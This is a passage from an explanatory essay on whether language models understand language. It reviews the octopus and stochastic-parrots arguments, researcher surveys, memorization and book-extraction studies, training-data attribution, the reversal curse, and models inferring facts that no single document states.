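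A language model's use of "Peano" also has a history of this kind, because people wrote about Peano and their writing shaped the model's parameters. Ants that happened to trace the name in the sand would not be referring to anyone, since their marks would have no such history. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that this history may be enough for a model's words to refer.

The idea is plausible, but what it establishes is limited in two ways. First, Saul Kripke, whose work made it prominent, thought that someone who picks up a name must also intend to use it for the same person as before, and it's an open question whether a model intends anything. Second, a speaker can refer to something while knowing very little about it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out that he could use the word "elm" to talk about elms although he couldn't tell one from a beech. On this view, the octopus may have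 been referring to coconuts all along and still been unable to help with the catapult.

As described in the previous section, Piantadosi and Hill reply that meaning lies mostly in the relations between concepts, which text records in abundance. Bender and Koller had already called similarity between words "only a weak reflection of actual meaning". They cite the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who compared learning meaning from symbols alone to learning Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where every definition leads to more words and never to the things they refer to.

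A language model learns far more relations between words than a dictionary contains. Even models trained only on text arrange colour words in a way that resembles how people see colours. But relations alone can't, at least in principle, rule out every systematic swap of labels. Suppose you know only which colours are neighbours on a wheel of twelve. If someone moves every label round by one place, everything you know remains true. Ordinary text contains more information, such as that blood is red and grass is green, but "blood" and "grass" are also words, so a swap could include them.

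How much this matters depends on the subject. The number five may be nothing more than its place among the other numbers, in which case a system that has all the relations between numbers is missing nothing, whereas a coconut is more than its relations to other things. The argument from form is therefore strongest for physical objects and weakest for arithmetic, which makes "Three plus five equals" an odd choice of example.

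The Java case led to a mathematical result. Bender and Koller concede that code on GitHub includes unit tests, which specify what a program should return for a given input, and that a learner equipped to interpret them would have partial grounding. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, studied a learner that can't run programs but can ask whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. It has to give each expression a representation μ such that

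μ(e) = μ(e′) exactly when e and e′ have the same value.

A learner can do this if every expression has the same value wherever it appears, as in sums without variables. It goes through all expressions in a fixed order and represents each one by the first it finds with an equal value. If the list begins 0, 1, 2 and so on, it represents both 3 + 5 and 2 × 4 as "8". With variables, the value of an expression such as x + 5 depends on what came before it. Merrill and colleagues proved that for some languages of that kind, no procedure can do the job, however many questions it asks.

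Both sides can use this result. It shows that indirect clues in text can carry a good deal of information about meaning, contrary to the flat claim that form isn't enough. But the successful learner learns only which expressions are equal, and could not tell if "8" were the name of a fruit. The negative result is also less damaging than it sounds, because it concerns perfect performance on the hardest languages in a class, and people get by in English without perfect performance.

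Bender and Koller's remaining evidence is that children don't learn language from text or sound alone. They cite studies in which Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't pick up German, and English-learning infants learned to distinguish Mandarin speech sounds after a little time with a Mandarin speaker but not from Mandarin television. These are poor analogies for a language model. Television shows pictures along with the words, so the children failed even though they had some grounding. The Mandarin study tested sounds, which are form, and language models can learn form from passive exposure, so whatever stopped the infants doesn't stop the models.

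Others think the argument begs the question. In a note on *You Are Not a Parrot*, a magazine profile of Bender, Stephen Downes argues that if human thought takes place in a neural network, it is essentially stochastic too. That is a fair objection to using "stochastic" as an insult, but it doesn't answer the octopus thought experiment, in which the octopus's problem is that it has never seen a coconut. People's neural networks learn from objects and other people as well as words. For the same reason, it doesn't help to compare language models with Deafblind people, who touch things, move around and communicate with others. Bender (2026) rejects this comparison in *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*.

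### Systems that learn from more than text

The simplest reply is that the argument no longer describes the systems people use, and Bender and Koller in effect say so themselves. They write that if training data add something to form, a learner could conceivably pick up meaning to the extent that the data represent what speakers intend. They exempt models that are later trained on reading comprehension, because those datasets specify how pieces of text relate to each other. They also call training models on photos or on dialogues marked for success an exciting avenue.

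Most chatbots in use in 2026 have had training of this sort. Many learn from captioned pictures, which the thought experiment with the dogs left out. The ratings used in post-training provide some information about whether a reply did what the person wanted, and tests on generated code provide information about what programs do, which was missing from the Java example.

Training on captions and ratings doesn't guarantee understanding. A caption connects the word "coconut" to a picture, not to an actual coconut, and ratings may teach a model what pleases people more than what they mean. But understanding can no longer be ruled out in principle, and the question is now how much a given model has learned from these additional sources. Bender hasn't drawn that conclusion. In El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), an interview about a book she wrote with the sociologist Alex Hanna, she says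 that language models only manipulate form. The 2020 argument isn't enough to support that claim about current products.

### What the phrase means in 2026

Two of the four authors published clarifications this year. In *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot* (March 2026), Mitchell limits the phrase to language models and excludes the larger "AI systems" that contain them. She uses "parroting" to mean that a model learns by following text piece by piece and later reproduces small spans that are likely to come next, not that it plays back whole texts. She says the framing was meant to expose the mistaken inference from "this produces fluent language" to "this is intelligent".

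The inference is mistaken, but "small spans" is vague. If a span can be a single word, everyone who writes in English is parroting. If it has to be a long passage, the claim is about memorization, which researchers can measure.

Bender followed in May with a post, *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, in which she calls the phrase a description rather than an empirical hypothesis. In November, she emphasized the reader's role in El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026). She says we imagine a mind behind a text because there is one when people write, and that companies encourage the illusion by having chatbots write "I".

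Critics have tended to treat the phrase "stochastic parrots" as one or more hypotheses. Manheim (2026), in *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, distinguishes seven claims people make with it and argues that critics of language models shift from one to another when they lose an argument.

| Reading | Claim | Manheim's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Markovian | The model only follows statistics about which token comes after which | Refuted |
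| Unreasoning | Whatever the output looks like, the process inside isn't reasoning | Hard to defend as a blanket claim |
| Optimization artifact | Training produces surface patterns that break on unfamiliar cases | Very ill, or dying |
| Frozen knowledge | A model can't revise its beliefs, because its parameters are fixed | Fails |
| Social-normative | Reasoners answer to other people for what they say, and models can't | Survives, but concerns social status and not ability |
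| Teleological | The model has no goals of its own | Dead, if it is an empirical claim |
| Spiritual | Real understanding is closed to models, whatever they do | Impossible to refute |

Manheim's case against the Markovian reading needs qualifying. In a Markov chain, the next step depends only on the current state, and a language model that reads a limited stretch of text fits that definition if the whole stretch counts as the state. The important difference is that the old models looked up probabilities in tables of counts, while a neural network computes them, and can do so for text that nobody has written before. The 2021 paper was probably not claiming that language models work like the old ones. A reader commenting on the post points out that the paper describes the move from counting models to neural ones as a series of big steps.

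The same reader noticed that the list also leaves out grounding, which is a more serious gap. The parrot paper took its view of understanding from the octopus argument, which isn't one of the seven. So even if Manheim is right about all seven, he hasn't refuted Bender and Koller's conclusion about reference.

This is why we need to distinguish the *strong parrot hypothesis*, that surface word statistics suffice to explain what a model does, from what the authors say they meant. Researchers have tested the hypothesis, for example with invented languages. Refuting it wouldn't refute Bender, because even if a model has general rules and a detailed internal picture of whatever it is reading about, she can still say that it has no communicative intent and that its words mean something only to us. For the same reason, nobody can use her description alone to predict that models will fail at a new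 task. They would also need evidence for the hypothesis.

Some statements of the argument have been predictions rather than descriptions. The 2020 remark about "any pure LM" was one, and a remark from a 2024 lecture by Bender was another, if taken literally. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'* reported her saying that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and that you might as well ask a Magic 8 Ball. But a Magic 8 Ball's answers have nothing to do with the question, and a model that gets every two-digit sum right is not guessing. She may have meant that nothing in the process selects for truth. That reasonably describes pretraining, which rewards a model for predicting false sentences as well as true ones, but not reinforcement learning on checked answers, where the reward depends on being right.

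Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and critic who has defended the parrot metaphor, says in *On Flocks* that he is stepping back from it for agentic systems, in which models call tools and each other. He prefers "stochastic flocks".

Sometimes the disagreement is about whether any evidence could count in a system's favor. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, write that even flawless execution of a task we associate with intelligence doesn't make a system intelligent. They quote the computer scientist Drew McDermott's 1976 warning about programmers who name a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND". He advised them to call it "G0034" instead and see whether they could convince anyone that G0034 implements some part of understanding. That is a demanding standard, but a program could meet it. Bender and Koller were similarly open to evidence in 2020, when they called it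 a very interesting question what exactly BERT and its relatives learn about meaning.

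## What do researchers believe?

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that language models come from. About half of those who took a side rejected the idea that any system could come to understand language from text alone, however much text it had. The survey is called the NLP Community Metasurvey because respondents also guessed how many of the others would agree with each statement.

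### Could a text-only model understand language?

The survey ran in May and June 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. Of the 480 people who completed it, 327 had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. The team reported results only for these 327, about 5% of the 6,323 people who qualified. Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree, disagree or opt out, for instance by calling the question ill-posed. The percentages leave out people who opted out.

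In one survey, 51% of respondents agreed that "some generative model trained only on text", with enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". On average, respondents guessed that 49% would agree.

The statement was about some possible model, with no limit on data or computing power, and a model could meet the "non-trivial" standard by understanding only a little. Someone who thought that GPT-3 understood nothing could still agree, so the result does not mean that half the field thought language models understood language in 2022. Michael and colleagues' label for the statement, "LMs understand language", could suggest otherwise, but respondents saw only the full wording.

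Because the claim is weak, disagreement with it is more informative than agreement. Most of the 49% who rejected it probably accepted something like Bender and Koller's argument that a model trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning.

Respondents also judged the same claim about a multimodal model, such as one with access to images or to data from a robot's sensors and motors, and 67% agreed. If everyone who accepted the text-only statement also accepted this one, then about half of the respondents thought text could be enough, a sixth thought a model needed something more, and a third rejected both statements. The argument from form can't fully explain why that third disagreed, because images and robot data supply what text lacks. They may think that a model has no intentions, or that only conscious beings understand, but the survey didn't collect reasons.

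Respondents were also asked whether we can, in principle, tell how well a model understands language from its scores on text-only benchmarks. Only 36% agreed, although respondents had guessed, on average, that 47% would. So at least 15 in every 100 thought that a text-only model could understand language but that such benchmarks couldn't measure how well. These views are compatible, since Blockhead would also do well on the benchmarks without understanding language. The statement says "in principle", so it covers more than the benchmarks that existed in 2022. Some of these respondents might have accepted other evidence, such as a long conversation or an examination of the network's internals.

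### What did they mean by "understand"?

The survey deliberately left "understand" undefined and asked respondents to answer according to how they thought the field should use the word. Many complained that this made the questions harder, though only 3–5% called any of them ill-posed.

The 51% who agreed with the text-only statement include people with quite different views. *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard, 2025) identifies five standard positions. They differ over whether plain language models have meaning or only chatbots trained on feedback, whether that meaning consists in inferences or in reference to things, and whether reference depends on causes inside or outside the model. Someone who follows Piantadosi and Hill would probably agree with the statement because text records how concepts relate, while someone persuaded by Mandelkern and Linzen might agree because a model's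 words have the right history. It's unclear how someone who thinks human feedback makes the difference should answer, because a model trained on people's ratings has arguably not trained "only on text".

Respondents who accepted the text-only statement were more likely to think that recent progress was leading towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), with a correlation of 0.42, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. They were less likely to think that the field would need explicit linguistic structure to solve some of its important problems (−0.38). Michael and colleagues see signs of "LM optimists" and "LM pessimists" here, but stress that the correlations are moderate and that people don't divide cleanly into camps. For example, only 17% of respondents agreed that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP, so most of those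 who thought a text-only model could understand language did not think scaling would be enough.

The average guess on scaling was 47%, nearly three times the true figure. This makes the accurate guess about text-only models less impressive. Respondents guessed by choosing one of five ranges, each 20 points wide, and people who don't know tend to choose the middle one. A guess near 50% will look accurate when the field is evenly split, as it was on text-only models.

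### Who answered in 2022?

The survey can't show whether the text-only statement had majority support. Even a random sample of 327 people would have a margin of error of about five percentage points, and this sample wasn't random. The team recruited through mailing lists, personal invitations and social media, and 37% of respondents had heard of the survey on Twitter.

Agreement with the text-only statement varied widely between groups. It was 61% in the United States and 31% in Europe, and 58% among men and 37% among women. Americans made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of the members of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main society. If we reduce the American share to 35% and leave everyone's answers as they were, overall agreement falls from 51% to about 46%. This correction is rough, since the society's members are not the same group as its recent authors,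 but it turns a narrow majority into a narrow minority.

### Are current systems intelligent?

*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of researchers in NLP, machine learning, neuroscience, linguistics and other fields. The survey ran from November 2024 to January 2025 and collected 303 complete responses. 29% of respondents agreed that current systems based on LLMs are intelligent, and 40% agreed when asked about future systems built on similar technology.

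The survey also asked respondents what they meant by intelligence, which is not the same thing as understanding. They selected the criteria relevant to their use of the word, and then those they thought current systems lack.

| Criterion | Meaning given in the survey | Relevant | Lacking in current systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | Handling new types of data and situations | 86% | 54% |
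| Adaptability | Coping with new environments or tasks | 83% | 55% |
| Reasoning | Logical inference | 83% | 59% |
| Knowledge acquisition | Gaining knowledge and skills | 79% | 44% |
| Problem solving | Solving problems in a familiar domain | 74% | 32% |
| Planning | Anticipating events and organizing actions | 70% | 58% |
| Perception | Extracting useful information from the environment and acting on it | 63% | 47% |
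| Language understanding | Left to the respondent | 57% | 36% |
| Creativity | Left to the respondent | 56% | 50% |
| Goal achievement | Accomplishing defined objectives | 55% | 32% |
| Interaction with the environment | Being embedded in a physical or virtual environment | 45% | 43% |
| Consciousness | Left to the respondent | 35% | 63% |
| Embodiment | Being situated in a physical environment | 23% | 53% |

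The last column shows the minimum share of respondents who thought current systems lack each property, because an unticked box doesn't mean the respondent thought the systems had it. For example, 47% didn't tick embodiment as lacking, even though ChatGPT has no body. They may have skipped criteria they thought irrelevant, or ticked only the failings that bothered them. So at least 36% thought these systems lack language understanding, but we can't conclude that the other 64% thought they have it.

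Højer and colleagues compare the 36% with the even split of 2022 and take the difference as a sign that opinion has changed. The comparison is unreliable because the two surveys asked different questions. The 2022 respondents said whether a text-only model could ever understand language, while the later ones ticked a box if they thought current chatbots didn't understand it. One person could consistently agree with the 2022 statement and tick the box. The two samples also came from different mixtures of fields.

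It's safer to compare rows of the same table. More than half of respondents said current systems lack generalization, but only a third said these systems can't solve problems in a familiar domain. Someone who thinks language models are pattern matchers would expect this difference, although respondents may also be more likely to tick criteria they care about.

About 77% of senior researchers disagreed that current systems are intelligent, while about 56% of students agreed. The 16% of respondents who said their goal was to create intelligent technology were more likely than the others to see intelligence in current systems, but the survey can't show whether the goal led to the belief or the reverse. When respondents picked which animals and machines on a list they would call intelligent, chatbots ranked between ants and amoebas.

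Some respondents objected to the form of the questions. One wrote that language models comprehend language better than any earlier system, but that no threshold separates intelligent things from unintelligent ones. Anyone who thinks understanding comes in degrees will find a yes-or-no question hard to answer for the same reason. Another 86 people started the survey without finishing it, and many stopped after the background questions. Højer and colleagues suggest this is because researchers find it hard to say what they mean by "intelligence", though people also abandon online surveys for more ordinary reasons.

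### Surveys that come close

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of AI research. To call a process reasoning, 78% of respondents required the ability to incorporate knowledge and 73% required the ability to provide explanations. Fewer required a guarantee of correct results (37%) or a formal system (24%). These answers leave open the possibility that language models reason.

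The same people doubted that such models would be enough on their own. When asked what minimum percentage of symbolic techniques human-level reasoning would need, 62% said at least half. Symbolic AI means programs that follow explicit rules, as a calculator does. It's hard to know how to measure that percentage. For example, if a language model writes and runs a short program for column addition, the model writes the code but the program does all of the adding. Only a little over 55% of those surveyed answered the questions on reasoning, and they were presumably the ones most interested in it. The survey's most widely reported result, covered in The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, is that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.

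A team at University College London ran a much larger survey, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). The team emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of those invited. The results were published in March 2026, but people responded in June and July 2024, before Højer's survey began. The paper reports no question on whether models understand anything. The closest is an open question about what worries respondents most, where 5% of answers concerned public misunderstanding of AI. One respondent worried that people don't recognize that current AI is "not intelligent but a fancy description of various statistical methods", treating the pattern-matching view as a fact that the public has missed. The 5% doesn't measure how many researchers share this view, because the category covers any kind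 of misunderstanding.

There doesn't seem to be a survey from 2025 or 2026 that asks researchers directly whether current language models understand language, nor a poll of philosophers on the question. Millière and Buckner's survey reviews arguments and doesn't count opinions. The closest result is still the 51% from 2022, which was about a hypothetical model. Højer's figures are about real systems, but these are now well over a year old, and researchers who have since used better ones may have changed their minds in either direction.

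### Why a vote can't settle it

Surveys are good evidence of what researchers believe. In 2022, the field had not accepted that text-only models could understand language, though some serious researchers thought they could.

Surveys of researchers are poor evidence about models. If the 2022 survey were repeated tomorrow and 80% agreed with the text-only statement, the cause might be new experiments, a looser use of the word "understand", or a younger group of respondents. Only the experiments would be evidence about models, and we could examine those directly.

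Expert opinion can be more informative than this. If 80% of structural engineers said that a bridge was about to collapse, it would be sensible to stay off it, because engineers agree on what a collapse is and can find out whether earlier warnings were right. Researchers who judge whether a model understands don't share a definition of understanding. In Højer's survey, 62% said that no adequate test of intelligence exists, so it's unclear how researchers would discover that they had been wrong.

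Researchers read many of the same papers, so their answers aren't independent either. Michael and colleagues say that a majority vote can't resolve these issues, and that some answers may reflect the camp a person identifies with as much as what they believe.

Researchers would probably have judged BERT more favorably in a poll taken before they found the cues behind its near-human score than in one taken afterwards, even though the network was the same. Some of the criteria in Højer's table, such as generalization, don't need a poll because researchers can measure them, as Hu and colleagues did with GPT-2.

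## How much of a model's output is memorized?

Researchers who have a model's training text can test directly for memorization by giving the model the beginning of a passage and checking whether it continues word for word. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines a string as extractable with k tokens of context if the model, given k tokens that come right before the string in the training text, produces the string by always choosing the most probable next token. For example, if the training text contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with those digits, the number is extractable with four words of context.

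The team tested GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, trained on the Pile, a public collection of 825 gigabytes of text. A passage counted as extractable only if the model reproduced the next 50 tokens, about 25 words, exactly. The share of extractable passages rose by 19 percentage points with each tenfold increase in model size. It also rose when passages appeared more often in the training text and when prompts were longer. The largest model completed 33% of the test passages from a 50-token prompt and 65% from a 450-token prompt.

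These percentages are high because the team deliberately filled this sample with passages that appear many times in the Pile. On a random sample, the largest model completed only about 7% of passages, even with 950 tokens of context.

A model can also complete a passage it has never seen if the passage is predictable, such as "1, 2, 3, 4". To measure how often this happens, the team gave GPT-2, which had trained on a different collection, the prompts from the repetitive sample. It completed about 6% of them, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. After allowing for predictable passages, Carlini and colleagues estimated that the largest model had memorized at least 1% of the Pile.

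That figure is a minimum because some memorized text comes out only after a long prompt. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) reports that short prompts also give less stable results. With a 32-token prompt from a passage, what the model reproduces depends partly on the text before the prompt. That text matters much less with a 128-token prompt.

### Whole books

Averages can hide extreme cases. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They drew half at random and chose the rest, which included popular titles and books by authors who were suing Meta.

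For each stretch of 50 tokens, they calculated the probability that the model would produce it exactly, given the 50 tokens before it. This is the product of the 50 token probabilities, so a model that gives every correct token a 90% chance has a 0.5% chance of getting all 50 right. They counted a stretch as memorized if its probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token.

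To check whether a threshold of one in a thousand was too lax, the team tested it on a novel published in 2025, after Meta had collected the training text for Llama 3.1. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, every passage fell below the threshold by a factor of more than a trillion.

Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3. But the passages it had memorized from *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* covered about 96% of the book, and those it would reproduce at least half the time covered 43%. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta, the figure was below 0.4% in every model. Most of the 200 books were more like *Sandman Slim*.

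The team then gave Llama 3.1 70B the opening characters "Mr. and Mrs. D" and let it continue from its own output. It produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page *Harry Potter* book, scoring 0.992 on a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match. The team otherwise supplied only the chapter headings, because the model tended to stop at the ends of chapters.

Popular books are probably memorized most because websites quote and copy them, but popularity can't explain everything. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 49% of *The Alchemist*, while models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba had memorized about 4% and 6%. Developers' choices about which text to train on and how often to repeat it also matter a lot.

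### How much can a model store?

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, object that producing a string doesn't prove that a model memorized it. If a model gives the correct 31-digit value of 2¹⁰⁰, it may have calculated it. They propose to measure memorization by how much better the model predicts a text than general knowledge would allow:

memorized bits = log₂ p(text, trained model) − log₂ p(text, reference model)

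The reference model represents general knowledge, and a negative result counts as zero. For ordinary text, the reference is a larger model with more training data. The measure therefore depends on how good the reference is, so the first experiments used random strings, which involve no general knowledge.

Each string had 64 tokens, drawn at random from a list of 2,048. Since 2,048 is 2¹¹, each token carries 11 bits and each string carries 704. If a trained model gives a string a probability of one half, identifying the string takes only one more bit, so the model has memorized the other 703. As the number of training strings grew, the total number of memorized bits rose and then levelled off. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at 25.1 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 complete strings. Across models, the limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter.

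Other experiments give different limits. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits, based on invented facts. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) also reports 2 bits, for a small set of extra parameters added to an existing model, but says the true capacity may be higher. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the random-string method and found about 0.8 bits. The limit evidently depends on the network and how it is trained.

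These differences hardly matter for a model as large as Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store 28.8 billion bits, or about 0.002 bits per training token. If general knowledge of language makes text so predictable that one bit per token is enough, which is a generous assumption, the model could store 28.8 billion tokens, or about one in 520 of those it was trained on.

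| Assumed capacity per parameter | Total for 8 billion parameters | Share of 15 trillion tokens, at one bit each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 bits (*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*) | 6.4 billion bits | 0.04% |
| 2 bits (estimate from invented facts) | 16 billion bits | 0.11% |
| 3.6 bits (Morris and colleagues) | 28.8 billion bits | 0.19% |
| 32 bits (every bit of the parameters at full precision) | 256 billion bits | 1.7% |

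The last row follows from the size of the model's file, without any experiment. A file of 256 billion bits can't hold more than 256 billion bits of information, and filling it with memorized text would leave no room for grammar, arithmetic or anything else. Most of the training text therefore can't be in the model word for word.

This is compatible with the *Harry Potter* result. At three bits per token, a novel of 100,000 tokens would take 300,000 bits, a tiny part of the 252 billion that a 70-billion-parameter model could store by Morris and colleagues' estimate. The limit on total capacity therefore doesn't prevent a model from memorizing a particular book. The model also needs to store a repeated passage only once, so if the training text is very repetitive, the share it can reproduce may be larger than the table suggests.

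When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorized until they ran out of capacity, then began to learn patterns that many passages share. The team connects this turning point with grokking. With enough text, and with duplicates carefully removed, the models completed passages from their training text no more often than passages they had never seen. The completions they did produce came from general prediction, though a simple word-for-word test would count them as extraction.

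### Tracing answers back to documents

Extraction tests prompt a model with passages from its training text, which users rarely do. Another approach is to start from a model's answer and search the training text for matches. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this for the OLMo models, whose training text the Allen Institute for AI makes public. For the largest, OLMo 2 32B, the tool searches 4.6 trillion tokens in a few seconds. It finds the longest pieces of an answer that appear word for word in the training text, then highlights those made of the rarest tokens, since a long or unusual phrase is less likely to match by accident.

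In a story OLMo wrote in the style of Tolkien, the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" matched fan fiction about hobbits in its training data. When OLMo correctly solved a problem from a US mathematics competition, one step, the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, matched a document in its post-training data.

The 210 example shows how hard it is to interpret a match. The model may have copied the step, or it may have learned the formula and written out the calculation in the usual way. Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document didn't necessarily cause the output. The tool also doesn't measure what percentage of an answer is memorized, because it highlights only some of the matches and everyone who writes English reuses common phrases.

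Exact matching can also miss copying. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace did well on seven-token snippets but fell far behind another method on snippets longer than 15 tokens with renamed variables, because each new name interrupts the match. A model that adapts a stored program could easily rename variables in this way.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for causes instead of matches. Ideally, they would have removed a document from the training text, trained the model again and checked whether the answer became less likely. That is far too expensive to do for millions of documents, so they estimated the effect with a formula:

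influence = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L

Here f is the log-probability of the answer, L is the model's loss on the document, and H describes how the total loss curves as the parameters change. The product −H⁻¹ · ∇L estimates how the parameters would shift if the document had slightly more weight in training. Multiplying it by ∇f gives the resulting change in the answer's log-probability. To check the method, the team removed highly influential documents from a model's fine-tuning data and retrained it. Accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

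Researchers studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They asked each model 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple maths questions, such as (7 − 4) × 7. They then ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on each answer and searched the top 500 for the answer.

| | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 55% | 30% |
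| Maths questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 7.4% | 0% |

For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the 5 million documents included some that contained the result of a step but didn't rank among the 500 most influential. The influential documents tended to show how to do the calculation. For all 20 questions about the slope of a line, the 35B model's top 100 included code or mathematics for finding a slope. A document that influenced one slope question usually influenced the others too, even though the numbers were different, whereas the influential documents for factual questions mostly differed from one question to the next.

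The study's main weakness is that its 5 million documents are a small sample of the pretraining text. If the models relied on rare documents for maths, the sample would probably have missed them. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely for sums with small numbers, and I'm inclined to agree, but they also left out the fine-tuning data, which could contain similar questions. Even if they are right, a model can learn from examples of a procedure without learning the procedure itself. A model that does arithmetic with a set of partial rules would also have learned those rules from many worked examples.

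### Learning "A is B" without "B is A"

Facts that a model has stored can be surprisingly hard to use. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington directed a film called *A Journey Through Time*. For 30 of these facts, every sentence put the name before the description, and for another 30, the description came first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. A third set gave facts in both orders, so that the model could learn that such sentences are reversible.

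When questions followed the order of the training sentences, GPT-3 gave the right description 50.0% of the time and the right name 96.7% of the time. When the order was reversed, accuracy was 0.0% for facts with the name first and 0.1% for facts with the description first. The correct name was no more probable than a random one. Larger models and different training settings didn't help.

Something similar seems to happen with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent's name, it could identify the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appears in GPT-4's training text, and its training to protect privacy may have suppressed some answers.

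GPT-4 easily reverses a fact that is in its prompt, so the problem lies in how training stores facts, not in an inability to infer "B is A" from "A is B". Berglund and colleagues suggest that training on "A is B" changes the parameters so that the model predicts B after A, but does not reward predicting A after B.

Later work supports this explanation. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which trains by filling in blanks as well as continuing text, got about 80% on a reversal test where Llama got 0%. A new fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues also greatly improved reversal by training models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. They argue that more ordinary text won't remove the problem, because most facts stay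 rare as the amount of text grows. The curse is therefore evidence of a weakness in a particular way of training and doesn't establish a limit on neural networks in general.

### Conclusions that no document states

If models could only store and repeat what documents say, they couldn't learn a fact that no document contains. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested this by giving five well-known cities code names, such as "City 50337" for Paris, and training GPT-3.5 further on about 5,000 statements per city. Each statement gave the city's distance or direction from another place, for example that City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney. None identified the city or mentioned a place within 2,000 km of it.

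After training, GPT-3.5 named the right city 56% of the time when asked what a code name stood for, without writing out any reasoning first. Random guessing among the five cities would be right 20% of the time. The model could also answer questions about the hidden city's country and typical food, which the training statements never mentioned.

The model may have worked out the city only when asked, by recalling some of the distances. To test this, the team put up to 200 of the training statements in the prompt of a GPT-3.5 model that hadn't trained on them. That model essentially failed to identify the cities, which suggests the trained model had worked them out during training. Another possible explanation is that a model uses remembered distances better than distances in a prompt.

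In another task, GPT-3.5 was trained only on inputs and outputs of simple functions with meaningless names. It could often write a correct definition, such as x + 14, and find the input for a given output. In a third task, it was trained on individual tosses of biased coins. In 22 of 24 cases, the team could tell from the trained models' answers whether a coin landed heads 70% or 80% of the time. Telling those two apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 tosses, so the models must have combined evidence from many training examples.

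The results were unreliable, however. GPT-3.5 failed to learn some functions, and when the training data mixed two unnamed functions, it identified the pair only somewhat better than chance. GPT-4 did better on the four tasks the team gave it. Treutlein and colleagues chose the tasks to show that this kind of inference is possible, so the scores don't measure how often it happens in ordinary pretraining.

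A model can identify Paris from distances but can't reverse a sentence about a film director, plausibly because gradient descent favours whatever makes the training text easier to predict. Treating City 50337 as Paris helps to predict thousands of distances at once, because the model already knows roughly where Paris is. Learning to name Daphne Barrington when given the film doesn't help to predict any sentence in which her name comes first. Treutlein and colleagues similarly suggest that models could run the functions backwards because they already knew how to invert simple functions. The models had no such knowledge to connect an invented director with an invented film.

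## Can retrieval or interpolation explain what models do?

A language model can't store most of its training text word for word, so anyone who thinks it only retrieves what it has read has to explain what it retrieves and how approximate the retrieval is. One well-known explanation comes from a science fiction writer, and three come from computer scientists.

In *The New Yorker* in 2023, the writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web. A JPEG file is smaller than the original picture because it leaves out detail, and the gaps are filled with something plausible when the picture is displayed. On this account, a model is a compressed copy of its training text, and its false statements are like smudges in a compressed photograph.

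François Chollet, who created the neural network library Keras, thinks of a model as a store of facts and small programs. On his account, a model asked to summarize a letter as a limerick retrieves a program for summarizing and one for writing limericks. It can blend programs it has into others that lie between them, but it can't produce a new kind of program for a task unlike any it has seen.

Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies planning at Arizona State University, calls what models do "approximate retrieval". In his view, they recall solutions to similar problems and adapt them, without working out what each step of a plan would lead to.

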